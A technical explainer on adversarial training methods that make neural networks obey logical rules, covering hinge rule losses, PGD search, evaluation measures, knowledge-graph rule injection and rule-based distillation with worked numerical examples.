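# Adversarial Training for Enforcing Logical Constraints on Neural Networks

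## How a network can be trained to obey a rule

Adversarial training for logical constraints is a family of methods for training a neural network to follow a rule that its users know to be true. A logical constraint, or rule, is a statement that must hold for every input of some kind, such as "if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A". The methods alternate between searching for inputs on which the current network breaks the rule and adjusting its weights to reduce the violation on those inputs.

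Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, illustrate the problem with the relation IS-A, which links a thing to a broader category. A model may give high scores to "cat is a feline" and "feline is an animal" but a low score to "cat is an animal". Their models are link predictors, networks that score possible facts in a knowledge graph (a database of facts, each made of a relation and two entities). A link predictor represents each entity as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a fact's score from the two entities' embeddings and the relation's parameters. It scores each pair of entities in isolation, and ordinary training adds up errors over single facts, so no term in the loss compares the three scores.

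A network can be accurate and still often break a logical rule. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradiction is symmetric, so if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. One of their networks, the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), correctly labelled 86.29% of the test pairs in SNLI, a standard dataset for the task. On the training pairs, it predicted a contradiction in 171,728 cases, but in 28,680 of them (16.70%) it did not predict one when the sentences were swapped. A second network, ESIM, was less than one percentage point more accurate on the test set, at 87.25%, yet it broke the rule less often, in 9.84% of cases. Test accuracy is therefore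 a poor guide to how often a model breaks the rule. The dataset labels each pair in one order only, so a mistake on the reversed pair does not lower the score. Minervini and Riedel also point to evidence that models reach high accuracy on such datasets by picking up regularities in the way annotators wrote the sentences.

One advantage of a rule over a label is that it can expose an error without anyone knowing the right answer. If a model's predictions about three sentences violate the transitivity of entailment, at least one prediction is wrong, whatever the sentences mean. Unlabelled inputs can therefore be used for training, but there can be too many to check one by one. The larger of the two real knowledge graphs that Minervini and colleagues used has 40,943 entities, and a transitivity rule with three variables applies to every ordered triple of them, or about 69 trillion triples.

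No sample can cover every possible input when inputs are continuous. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a benchmark built on a neural network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network uses five measurements, including distance, angles and speeds, to choose one of five advisories. One rule its engineers wrote is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Infinitely many combinations of measurements fit this description, but a dataset holds only finitely many. A sample can therefore reveal a violation but cannot prove that the network always obeys the rule. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, a network cannot learn properties of this kind from data alone.

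### From a rule to a loss

Most rules in this literature have the form "if the body holds, the head holds". In the IS-A example, the body is "X is a Y, and Y is a Z" and the head is "X is a Z". The letters are variables that range over all entities. Replacing a rule's variables with particular entities, sentences or inputs gives a grounding of the rule, such as "if a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal, then a cat is an animal". A counterexample is a grounding on which the network accepts the body and rejects the head. A counterexample to the IS-A rule is a combination of three entities, while one to the ACAS Xu rule would be a single set of measurements.

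Gradient-based training needs more than a yes or no about whether a grounding violates the rule, because small changes to the weights usually leave a yes or no unchanged. It needs a number that falls as the violation shrinks. Minervini and colleagues use the hinge rule loss, which they call an inconsistency loss:

rule loss = max(0, body score − head score)

Whenever the body is true, the head must be true too, so the head should score at least as high as the body. For example, contradiction is symmetric, so a network that gives probability 0.9 to "sentence 1 contradicts sentence 2" and 0.2 to "sentence 2 contradicts sentence 1" breaks the rule, and the loss is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Exchanging the sentences gives another grounding, which satisfies the rule. The body now scores 0.2 and the head 0.9, so the difference is negative and the loss is 0.

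When the body has several parts, both papers give it the score of its lowest-scoring part. If "cat is a feline" scores 0.95, "feline is an animal" 0.9 and "cat is an animal" 0.3, the body scores 0.9 and the loss is 0.6. Taking the minimum is one of several ways to turn "and" into arithmetic. Other systems translate formulas containing "or", "not" and comparisons into losses.

The hinge loss can penalise a network that obeys the rule. A network that gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one direction and 0.6 in the other predicts a contradiction both times, as the rule requires, yet incurs a loss of 0.3. The loss also does not indicate which score is wrong, since raising the head's score and lowering the body's reduce it equally well. A network that never predicts a contradiction has almost no rule loss. Only the ordinary loss on labelled data prevents this outcome, which is why the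 methods keep it in the objective beside the rule loss.

### Searching for the worst input

The search comes from work on adversarial examples. These are inputs that look almost the same as ordinary data and that a network nevertheless classifies wrongly, such as a photograph with a few imperceptibly altered pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast both the attack and the defence as parts of one problem. For each data point they define a set of allowed perturbations. An inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that makes the network's loss as large as possible, and an outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small. Replacing the worst-case classification loss with a rule loss, and keeping the ordinary loss on the clean data, gives the objective that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues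 (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, state in general form:

minimise over θ: the average over data (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over x′ in S(x) of R(θ, x′) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the prediction loss, R for the rule loss, S(x) for the region in which the rule must hold, and λ for the importance of the rule relative to the data. The maximum corresponds to the "for all" in the rule, because if the worst input in the region satisfies the rule, every other input there does too.

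In vision, the region is usually a small box around an image, but for rules about language or knowledge graphs it need not be small or centred on anything. Minervini and Riedel search for sets of sentences that break a rule, and these may differ considerably from the training sentences as long as a language model rates them as plausible.

The standard tool for the inner search in a continuous space is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a box-shaped region, one step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and brings the point back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the region. (The name refers to descent because climbing a loss is the same as descending its negative.)

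For example, a toy network with two inputs has a body score of v·x₁ and a head score of w·x₂, with weights v = 1 and w = 2. The data point is (0.50, 0.20), and each coordinate may change by at most 0.10, so the permitted region is a square with x₁ from 0.40 to 0.60 and x₂ from 0.10 to 0.30. At the data point, the body score is 0.50 and the head score is 0.40, so the rule loss is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (1, −2). This form of PGD keeps only the signs, (+1, −1), and multiplies them by a step size, here 0.06. The new point is (0.56, 0.14), which is inside the square, so the projection doesn't change it. The loss there is 0.56 − 0.28 = 0.28. A second step leads to (0.62, 0.08), which is outside the square. The projection moves both coordinates back to the boundary, giving (0.60, 0.10), where the loss is 0.40. In this simple case, that corner has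 the highest loss in the square.

The outer update uses the gradient of the rule loss at the corner, which is 0.60 with respect to v and −0.10 with respect to w. A descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes v to 0.94 and w to 2.01, and the loss at the corner falls from 0.40 to 0.363. Almost all of the drop comes from a lower body score. This is particular to these numbers, but it shows how the rule loss alone can push a network towards scoring the "if" part as false. In real training, the gradient of the prediction loss enters the same update and counteracts the change wherever the data support the body. The search then starts again, because the worst point for the new weights may lie elsewhere.

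The search is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters for image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss could exist.

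Their evidence concerns the ordinary classification loss. Unlike that loss, the hinge has zero gradient wherever the rule holds, so a search that starts there cannot move. Suppose the search in the toy example starts at (0.45, 0.28), where the body scores 0.45 and the head 0.56. The rule loss and its gradient are both exactly 0, so PGD stays there and misses the corner of the same square where the loss is 0.40. Flinkow and colleagues describe this defect in several existing logics for training. The usual precaution is to restart from many random points. Another remedy is a loss that continues below zero when the rule holds by a margin, so that the gradient still points towards the nearest violation.

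### Where to score the rule, and how

Training a network to obey a rule requires choosing which inputs to score the rule on and how to turn a violation into a number. The inputs can be the training data, random samples, or counterexamples found by a search. The number can come from the hinge loss or from a fuller translation of logic into arithmetic. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call the choice of sampling method "orthogonal" to the choice of constraint. The sampling method can also be chosen independently of the loss.

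A method can be both adversarial and loss-based, because "adversarial" describes where the inputs come from and "loss-based" describes how the violation enters training. The 2017 method for knowledge graphs is both, since it searches for embeddings that maximise a hinge loss. Pylon, a programming framework for training with constraints, is only loss-based. It constrains a network's outputs but does not search for inputs that violate the constraint, according to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025). Standard adversarial training of an image classifier searches for inputs that the classifier handles badly and scores them with the ordinary classification loss, without a separate logical formula. "Adversarial" has an unrelated meaning in generative adversarial networks, where it refers to a contest between a network that produces fake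 data and one trained to distinguish it from real data.

Searching for violations helps because a random grounding that already satisfies the rule has zero hinge loss and zero gradient, so the network learns nothing from it. Minervini and colleagues give this as a reason why earlier methods that drew random entities often made less effective updates. An iterative search takes more computation, though, because it runs the network forwards and backwards many times for each weight update. In a 2025 experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Flinkow and colleagues used 20 PGD iterations and 30 random restarts.

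### Three measures of success

Researchers also distinguish between random, searched and exhaustive checking when they evaluate a trained network. Casadio and colleagues defined three measures, each for a different practical question.

Constraint accuracy is the share of points, sampled at random from the permitted regions around the test data, at which the rule holds. It estimates how rarely an ordinary user will run into a violation. Constraint security is the share of test points for which the rule still holds at the worst nearby input that an attack, usually PGD, can find. Verified satisfaction, which Casadio and colleagues call constraint satisfaction, is the share of test cases for which a solver proves that the region contains no counterexample. DL2, a 2019 system for training networks with logic, used "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security.

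The gaps between these measures can be large. In their 2025 MNIST experiment, Flinkow and colleagues tested the rule that changing each pixel by at most 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) must not change any output by more than 0.05. A network trained on the data alone classified 99.30% of test images correctly, with constraint accuracy of 85.64% and constraint security of 0.49%. A search found violations around almost every image, but random perturbations mostly missed them. Casadio and colleagues saw constraint accuracy of 100% for a similar rule and disregarded the measure as deceptively high.

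An attack can also overstate how well a network obeys a rule. In 2026 Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with a rule loss based on Gödel logic, which uses the minimum for "and". The rule required the correct digit to keep the highest score under pixel changes of up to 0.2. Constraint security averaged 94.7%, but verified satisfaction averaged 0%. The solver ran on a random subset of the test images and timed out on only 0.4% of its cases, so it found an actual counterexample in nearly all the others. The vanishing gradient described above is a plausible cause, since an attack that follows the gradient can miss counterexamples where the loss is flat. Constraint security is therefore an upper bound on what a solver could prove for the same test points, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

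## Rules learned from a teacher model and from sampled facts, 2015–2018

Before 2017, some researchers who wanted a network to satisfy a rule scored the rule on groundings taken from the dataset and added the result to the training loss. Others adjusted the network's predictions to fit the rule and trained the network to imitate the adjusted predictions. Researchers did not yet search for inputs that broke the rule.

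### Rule losses on sampled facts

Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel (2015), in *Injecting Logical Background Knowledge into Embeddings for Relation Extraction*, worked on filling a knowledge graph with facts drawn from text. They replaced each rule with its groundings on the entity pairs in the data and added one loss term per grounding. Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016), in *Lifted Rule Injection for Relation Embeddings*, explain how the method scores a grounding. It reads "if the body holds, the head holds" as "it is not the case that the body holds and the head does not", and multiplies probabilities accordingly:

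probability of the rule = 1 − P(body) · (1 − P(head))

The rule "if X is a professor at Y, then X is an employee at Y" has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28 when the model assigns 0.9 to the professor fact and 0.2 to the employee fact. Raising the employee fact's probability to 0.95 raises the rule's probability to 0.955. Training maximises the probability of such groundings (rules with specific entities in place of X and Y) together with the probability of the observed facts.

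The multiplication treats body and head as independent, which they may not be. In an example from Demeester and colleagues, two relations mean the same thing and a model assigns 0.5 to both. The rule is certain to hold, but the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so training keeps adjusting scores that need no correction.

Minervini and colleagues describe KALE, a 2016 system by Shu Guo and colleagues, as a variant of this method. They criticise both methods for drawing random entities. Random groundings often satisfy a rule already, because an implication holds whenever its body is false, and most combinations of entities make the body false. If a knowledge graph has 10,000 people, 1,000 universities and 5,000 professorships, a random person and university make the body of the professor rule true once in 2,000 draws on average. The adversarial method of Minervini and colleagues later outperformed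 KALE with the same rules.

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the rule's probability, a typical random pair has little effect on training. With 0.01 for the body and 0.02 for the head, the rule already has a probability of 0.99, and the gradient with respect to the head's probability has a magnitude of about 0.01. For the professor, whose scores of 0.9 and 0.2 violate the rule, the magnitude is about 3.2, roughly 300 times as large.

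Drawing more samples is a poor remedy, because a transitivity rule has a thousand times as many groundings when there are ten times as many entities. Demeester and colleagues note that even a rule with one variable, "every man is mortal", would produce a very large number of loss terms on a large database. Keeping only the pairs that occur in the training data with one of the rule's relations still takes a lot of computation, and it does not guarantee that the rule holds for facts outside the training data.

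Another weakness, according to Minervini and colleagues, is that both methods let the rule loss change entity embeddings as well as relation parameters. A model can then fix a violation involving one professor by moving that professor's vector, without changing how it treats professors in general, so entities that are rarely sampled may not benefit.

These rule losses still helped where data were scarce. In his doctoral thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), Rocktäschel removed every training fact for the relations he wanted to predict, leaving only text patterns and rules. Logical deduction alone did poorly because few known facts matched the "if" part of any rule. Applying the rules to a trained model's predictions did much better. The best results came from building the rules into the vectors, either by applying them before training or by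 optimising facts and rules together.

### Ordering the relation vectors

Demeester and colleagues found a way to impose a rule without grounding it. Their model gives each relation and each pair of entities a vector, and scores a fact by the dot product of the two. A rule with a single relation in its body holds for every pair if b·t ≤ h·t for every pair vector t, where b and h are the vectors of the body and head relations. This inequality holds if no component of t is negative and no component of b exceeds the corresponding component of h.

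Take b = (0.2, −1.0) and h = (0.6, −0.3). For the pair t = (0.9, 0.1), the body scores 0.08 and the head 0.51, as the rule requires. The same would be true of any other pair with non-negative components. If the model allowed t = (−0.9, 0.1), the body would score −0.28 and the head −0.57, and the rule would fail even though b lies below h. Demeester and colleagues therefore pass every pair's vector through a function that keeps its components between 0 and 1. They then add one loss per rule:

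lifted loss = sum over components i of max(0, bᵢ − hᵢ + 0.01)

This loss bounds the rule loss on all pairs at once. Rescaling a pair's vector so that its components sum to 1 makes the difference between its body and head scores a weighted average of the differences bᵢ − hᵢ. The loss is convex, so the loss of an average is never larger than the average of the losses. The margin of 0.01 keeps the gradient from vanishing before the ordering holds. The computation needed for a rule depends on the length of the vectors, which was 100 in the experiments, and not on the number of entities. A pass through the training data took 6.33 seconds without rules and 6.97 seconds with 427 rules.

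For their main experiment, they took word hierarchies from the dictionary database WordNet, in which a diplomat is a kind of official, and derived rules about text patterns in New York Times articles. They checked all 427 rules by hand and kept 36. They measured weighted mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as correct facts move up the ranking. The score was 0.65 for the basic model, 0.67 with the restriction on the pairs' vectors and 0.69 with the rules as well. Half of the improvement came from the restriction alone. None of the rules had a test relation as its conclusion, so any contribution from the rules was indirect.

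A separate test compared each rule with its converse. The model without rules mostly learned that two relations were similar, not which one implied the other. It gave pairs from the text pattern for "father" an average score of 0.72 under "parent", but gave pairs from "parent" 0.89 under "father". With the rules, these averages became 0.96 and 0.00. Across all 36 rules, the average was 0.95 in the direction of the rule and 0.28 in the reverse direction, against 0.74 and 0.70 without rules. However, the score for pairs from "ambassador" under "diplomat" fell from 0.93 without the rules to 0.31 with them, although the ordering was right. Demeester and colleagues caution that their training method ranks facts, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

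With no training facts for the target relations, the lifted method scored 0.35, slightly below the 0.38 of Rocktäschel's sampled loss. It scored higher than the sampled loss once training included more than 7.5% of those facts. Demeester and colleagues attribute the improvement over the sampled loss to their ranking loss, which Rocktäschel's method could not use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how each method handles rules.

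The method's main limit is that it handles only implications from one relation to another on the same pair of entities. Because each pair has its own vector, the vectors for "cat, feline", "feline, animal" and "cat, animal" have no built-in connection, and ordering the relation vectors cannot express transitivity. It cannot express the symmetry of contradiction either, because a pair and its reversal have separate vectors. Demeester and colleagues left "and", "or" and "not" to future work.

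Guo, Wang and colleagues, the group behind KALE, raised a different objection in *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules* (2017). They objected that most earlier methods injected the rules only once and accepted only hard rules, which allow no exceptions. Outside knowledge graphs, a method published the year before had already recomputed the influence of the rules throughout training and given each rule a confidence.

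### A teacher built from the student

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network, usually a larger one that is already trained. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) build the teacher from the student. At each training step, they shift the student's current predictions to better satisfy the logic rules and use the result as a training target for the student.

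For an input x, let p(y) be the student's probability for label y. A rule assigns each label a truth value r(y) between 0 and 1, which measures how well that label fits the rule. The teacher is a distribution q that should stay close to p while making the expected truth value of the rule close to 1. Hu and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. For a single rule with confidence λ, the problem is:

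minimise over q and ξ ≥ 0: KL(q‖p) + C·ξ, subject to λ·(1 − E_q[r]) ≤ ξ

Here E_q[r] is the average truth value when labels follow q, the slack ξ is the amount by which q may fall short of the rule, and C is the price of that slack. Since slack costs something, the best choice is the smallest permitted value, ξ = λ(1 − E_q[r]). Substituting it leaves one expression to minimise:

Σ_y q(y) · [ log(q(y)/p(y)) + Cλ(1 − r(y)) ]

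Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, with a multiplier α that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, gives log q(y) = log p(y) − Cλ(1 − r(y)) − 1 − α. The last two terms are the same for every label and only rescale the result, so:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(−Cλ(1 − r(y))) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The teacher keeps the student's probability for a label that satisfies the rule fully and discounts the others exponentially before rescaling. An infinite λ makes the rule hard, because any label that violates it then receives probability zero. With several rules or groundings, their penalties add up inside the exponential. Computing the teacher requires no gradient search, only the student's predictions and the truth values.

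Under their sentiment rule, a sentence of the form "A but B", such as "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", should have the same sentiment as B. The rule consists of two implications: if the sentence is positive then B is positive, and if B is positive then the sentence is positive. Hu and colleagues average the truth values of the two. If the network gives B alone a probability s of being positive, the rule has a truth value of (1 + s)/2 for the label "positive" and (2 − s)/2 for "negative".

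Suppose the student gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.4 of being positive and gives the clause about the acting 0.9. The truth values are 0.95 for "positive" and 0.55 for "negative". Hu and colleagues set C = 6 and λ = 1, which makes the discount factors exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.741 and exp(−2.7) ≈ 0.067. Multiplying by the student's probabilities gives 0.296 and 0.040, and rescaling gives the teacher a probability of 0.88 for "positive", which reverses the student's prediction. If the student had been undecided about B, with s = 0.5, both truth values would have been 0.75 and the teacher would have equalled the student, so the quality of the correction depends on how well the student classifies B.

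The student then trains on a mixed objective:

(1 − π) · loss against the true label + π · loss against the teacher's prediction

The weight π starts at zero and grows during training, because a teacher derived from an untrained student is of little use. The second term needs no label, so training can also use unlabelled sentences. After training, either the student or the teacher can be used for prediction. The student predicts without the rule, while the teacher needs it to apply the formula for q once more to the student's output, a step called projection.

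On SST2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, the base network reached 87.2% accuracy, the student 88.8% and the teacher 89.3%. The teacher's gains over the base network were smaller on two other review datasets, from 81.3% to 81.7% on one and from 84.3% to 85.3% on the other. Hu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using the rule on SST2. Penalizing disagreement between the sentence and clause B gave 87.5%, and projecting the trained base network without distillation gave 87.9%. With only 5% of the training sentences, the teacher beat the base network by 2.6 percentage points, which fits the expectation that rules help more when labels are few.

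The second application was named entity recognition, in which a network tags each word as part of a person's name, an organisation's name and so on. The tags also mark positions within a name, so some sequences are impossible. For example, a word inside an organisation's name cannot directly follow the first word of a person's name. Hu and colleagues made such restrictions hard rules. They also added a softer rule that items in the same list probably belong to the same category. In "1. Juventus, 2. Barcelona", the first item is a football club, so the second is probably the club and not the city.

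On the CoNLL-2003 benchmark, the base network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.55. With both types of rule, the student reached 89.93 and the teacher 91.18. The student gained 0.38 points and the teacher 1.63, so the network's weights held less than a quarter of the benefit. Hu and colleagues explain that these rules link neighbouring tags and tags in different sentences, and that the teacher can choose all the linked tags jointly. The list rule added little, but only about 1.7% of the names occurred in lists.

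### What remained after 100 runs

The sentiment gains replicated poorly. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) first trained the plain base network 100 times on sentence labels, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%, a spread of 3.7 points, which is more than twice the 1.6-point gain that Hu and colleagues had credited to distillation. Krishna and colleagues then ran the published code with its original settings, again with 100 seeds, and averaged the results.

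| Method | Accuracy reported by Hu and colleagues | Average over 100 seeds | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation only (student) | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Projection only | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Distillation and projection (teacher) | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

The full method's gain shrank from 2.1 points to 1.1, and projection accounted for nearly all of the remaining gain. Distillation alone added 0.3 points, and almost nothing when projection followed. Projection can only change predictions for "A but B" sentences, which make up about 210 of the 1,821 test sentences. Its 9.31-point gain on those sentences amounts to about 20 corrected predictions, which account for its entire gain on the test set.

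Krishna and colleagues also measured how far projection had to move each model's predictions on "A but B" sentences, which shows more directly than accuracy whether a student has absorbed the rule. The average KL divergence was 0.27 for the base network and 0.26 for the distilled student, so distillation brought the network hardly any closer to the rule.

The mixed objective may explain this. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training on both the label and the teacher's prediction is the same as training on their weighted average. In the example about the plot and the acting, a true label of "positive" and π = 0.5 give a target of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94, instead of the 1 given by the label alone. When the teacher and the label agree, the teacher only softens the target, and when they disagree, it pulls the student away from the label. The teacher provides the whole target only on unlabelled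 sentences, which these reruns did not include.

Better word representations improved accuracy more than the rule did. Krishna and colleagues gave the same network ELMo embeddings, which come from a language model trained on millions of sentences and represent each word in its context. In runs with sentence labels only, average accuracy rose from 85.98% to 88.89%, and accuracy on "A but B" sentences rose from 78.69% to 86.51%. The divergence from the rule fell to 0.13, although training had not involved the rule. Projecting the ELMo model onto the rule gave no statistically significant improvement.

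The rule itself may also be less reliable than it looks. Nine crowd workers rated each of the test sentences containing a "but" structure or a negation, and many turned out to be ambiguous. Projection helped most on the ambiguous sentences. As Krishna and colleagues restricted the test to sentences on which the workers agreed more strongly, the benefit shrank, and at the strictest levels projection lowered average accuracy.

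Their study covers one rule on one dataset, and they did not rerun the named-entity experiments. But the original named-entity results had already shown a large gap between teacher and student, so in both tasks most of the benefit depended on applying the rule at prediction time. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) still uses the rule, applying it to sentiment labels from crowd workers.

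### Distillation with adversarial examples

Hu and colleagues trained their student on the teacher's corrections only for sentences in the dataset. Other researchers combined distillation with a search for informative inputs, but they did so for image classifiers and without logical rules.

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, trained a small student network to copy a larger teacher network's decision boundaries between classes. They start from a training image that both networks classify correctly and choose another class, favouring classes to which the teacher assigns higher probability. They then change the image along the gradient of the teacher's scores until the chosen class scores just above the original one. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on both the original and the changed image.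 On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, an eight-layer student reached 86.02% accuracy when trained alone, 86.66% with ordinary distillation and 87.32% with the added images. The method searches for images near the teacher's decision boundary, rather than for inputs on which the network being trained violates a rule.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, search against the student instead. For each image x, they use PGD to find a small change δ that makes the student's classification loss as large as possible, and then minimise over the student's weights:

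average over data (x, y) of [ α·t² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − α) · L(S(x), y) ]

S and T are the softened output probabilities of the student and teacher, t is the temperature that controls the softening, L is the ordinary classification loss, and α balances the two terms. The student must give the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. It thereby learns robustness, or stability under small changes. This could be written as a rule, "every image close to x receives the same class as x", but the objective has no term for any other rule a user might want. The teacher's outputs are also unadjusted, unlike those of Hu and colleagues' teacher.

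Their experiments show that the choice of training inputs can matter a lot in distillation. An adversarially trained teacher classified 44.46% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. A smaller student that imitated it on clean images alone reached 38.21%, while one that trained on the worst altered images reached 50.22%, more than the teacher. Imitation on clean images was also unreliable. A larger teacher with a robust accuracy of 45.75% produced a student with only 5.46%, and on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, a teacher with 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%. More recent work on robust distillation includes *ProARD* (2025), a method for producing a wide range of robust students.

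## Searching for rule violations in knowledge graphs, 2017

In 2017, Minervini and colleagues introduced adversarial set regularisation (ASR), which searches for entity vectors on which a link predictor breaks a rule and trains the predictor to satisfy the rule on them. Earlier rule losses used random entities. ASR accepts any rule in which one or more facts joined by "and" imply a single further fact. This includes transitivity, which Demeester and colleagues could not express by ordering relation vectors.

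### How a link predictor scores a fact

Knowledge graphs are incomplete, and link prediction is the task of finding the missing facts. To suggest a country's capital, for example, a link predictor scores every entity in the graph and ranks them by score. Minervini and colleagues tested their method on two existing link predictors, DistMult and ComplEx, which represent both entities and relations as vectors.

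DistMult multiplies the three vectors component by component and adds up the products:

score of r(x, y) = Σᵢ rᵢ · xᵢ · yᵢ

DistMult scores every relation as if it were symmetric, because exchanging x and y leaves every product unchanged. For example, it gives "cat is an animal" and "animal is a cat" the same score.

ComplEx removes this limitation by using complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part:

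score of r(x, y) = real part of Σᵢ rᵢ · xᵢ · ȳᵢ

The bar over y reverses the sign of its imaginary part, so the order of the entities matters. For example, with the single-component vectors r = 0.2 + 0.7i, x = 1 and y = i, the score of r(x, y) is 0.7 and the score of r(y, x) is −0.7. If the imaginary part of r were zero, the two scores would be equal.

A knowledge graph lists only true facts, so training needs artificial false ones. Researchers usually make them by replacing one entity in a true fact with another and assuming the result is false if the graph does not list it. Minervini and colleagues train the predictor to score true facts at least 1 and false ones at most −1. The predictor could reduce its loss just by lengthening the entity vectors, since longer vectors give larger scores. To prevent this, the method keeps every entity vector either on the unit sphere, where vectors have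 length 1, or in the unit cube, where every component lies between 0 and 1. This choice determines which rules the predictor can learn.

### Searching over invented entities

ASR gives each variable in a rule its own vector, which need not belong to any entity in the graph. The rule that IS-A is transitive has three such vectors, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The search adjusts them to maximize the hinge rule loss, keeping them within the same sphere or cube as the real entity vectors.

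Finding the three real entities that most violate a three-variable rule means trying combinations, because entities are discrete and have no gradient to follow. Vectors are continuous, so a search over them can follow the gradient of the rule loss towards larger violations. The search adjusts one vector for each variable in the rule. With 100 real-valued components per vector, a search for a transitivity violation adjusts 300 numbers, whether the graph has a thousand entities or a million. If the largest possible rule loss in the search region were zero, the rule would also hold for entities added later, because their vectors would lie in the same region.

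The invented vectors stay fixed during the weight update, so the gradient of the rule loss reaches only the relation vectors, whereas in the earlier methods it also reached the entity vectors. Minervini and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns general connections between relations rather than knowledge about particular facts.

Enforcing the rule across the whole sphere or cube demands more than the rule itself does, because the graph's entities occupy only a few of the infinitely many points. Training may therefore correct the relation vectors for combinations of points that no real entities resemble.

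Training alternates between two stages for 100 epochs:

1. The search climbs the gradient of the rule loss, as in PGD, starting from the vectors of randomly chosen entities. The projection sets components below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1 (cube) or divides each vector by its length (sphere). Minervini and colleagues tried 1 and 10 steps.
2. The link predictor then takes 1 or 10 descent steps on the sum of its loss on facts and the weighted rule loss at the vectors just found. The loss on facts changes both entity and relation vectors. The weights they tried for the rule loss ranged from 1 to 10,000.

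With several rules, the method runs one search per rule and adds the losses. Minervini and colleagues call the search the adversary and the link predictor the discriminator. The adversary consists only of the vectors that the search adjusts, so it is not a second network.

### The worst violation in closed form

For some rules, a formula gives the largest possible violation and makes the search unnecessary. Take a rule with one relation in the body and one in the head, such as "if X has the capital Y, then X contains Y". Let b be the vector of the body relation, r the vector of the head relation, and d = b − r. Under DistMult, the amount by which the body outscores the head is:

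Σᵢ bᵢxᵢyᵢ − Σᵢ rᵢxᵢyᵢ = Σᵢ dᵢxᵢyᵢ

In the unit cube, each product xᵢyᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the other components. The sum is largest when xᵢyᵢ is 1 wherever dᵢ is positive and 0 wherever dᵢ is negative:

worst rule loss in the cube = Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ)

On the unit sphere the components are not independent, because the squares of each vector's components must add up to 1. The sum cannot exceed the largest |dᵢ| multiplied by Σᵢ|xᵢ||yᵢ|, and for two vectors of length 1 that second factor is at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound is attainable. Let j be the component where |dⱼ| is largest, set xⱼ = 1 and yⱼ = 1 or −1 to match the sign of dⱼ, and set everything else to 0. Hence:

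worst rule loss on the sphere = maxⱼ |dⱼ|

Minervini and colleagues reach the same two results with Lagrange multipliers.

Suppose d = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1). The worst loss on the sphere is 0.3 for both the rule and its converse, "r implies b", for which the difference is −d = (−0.3, 0.2, −0.1). In the cube, the worst loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for the rule and 0.2 for its converse.

The sphere therefore cannot express a one-way implication. Its penalty for "capital implies contains" always equals its penalty for "contains implies capital", and both are zero only when the two relation vectors are identical. This is because the sphere contains the opposite of every vector. Replacing x by −x reverses the sign of both scores, so if the head scores at least as high as the body for x, it scores at most as high for −x. A rule that holds for both x and −x must make the two scores equal. Vectors in the cube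 have no negative components, so the loss there is zero whenever no component of b exceeds the corresponding component of r, and the converse rule can still fail.

The cube formula is the lifted loss of Demeester and colleagues without its 0.01 margin. Their model is the special case of DistMult in which x represents a pair of entities and every component of y is 1. The 2017 work therefore explains their ordering of relation vectors as a way to protect against the worst possible pair.

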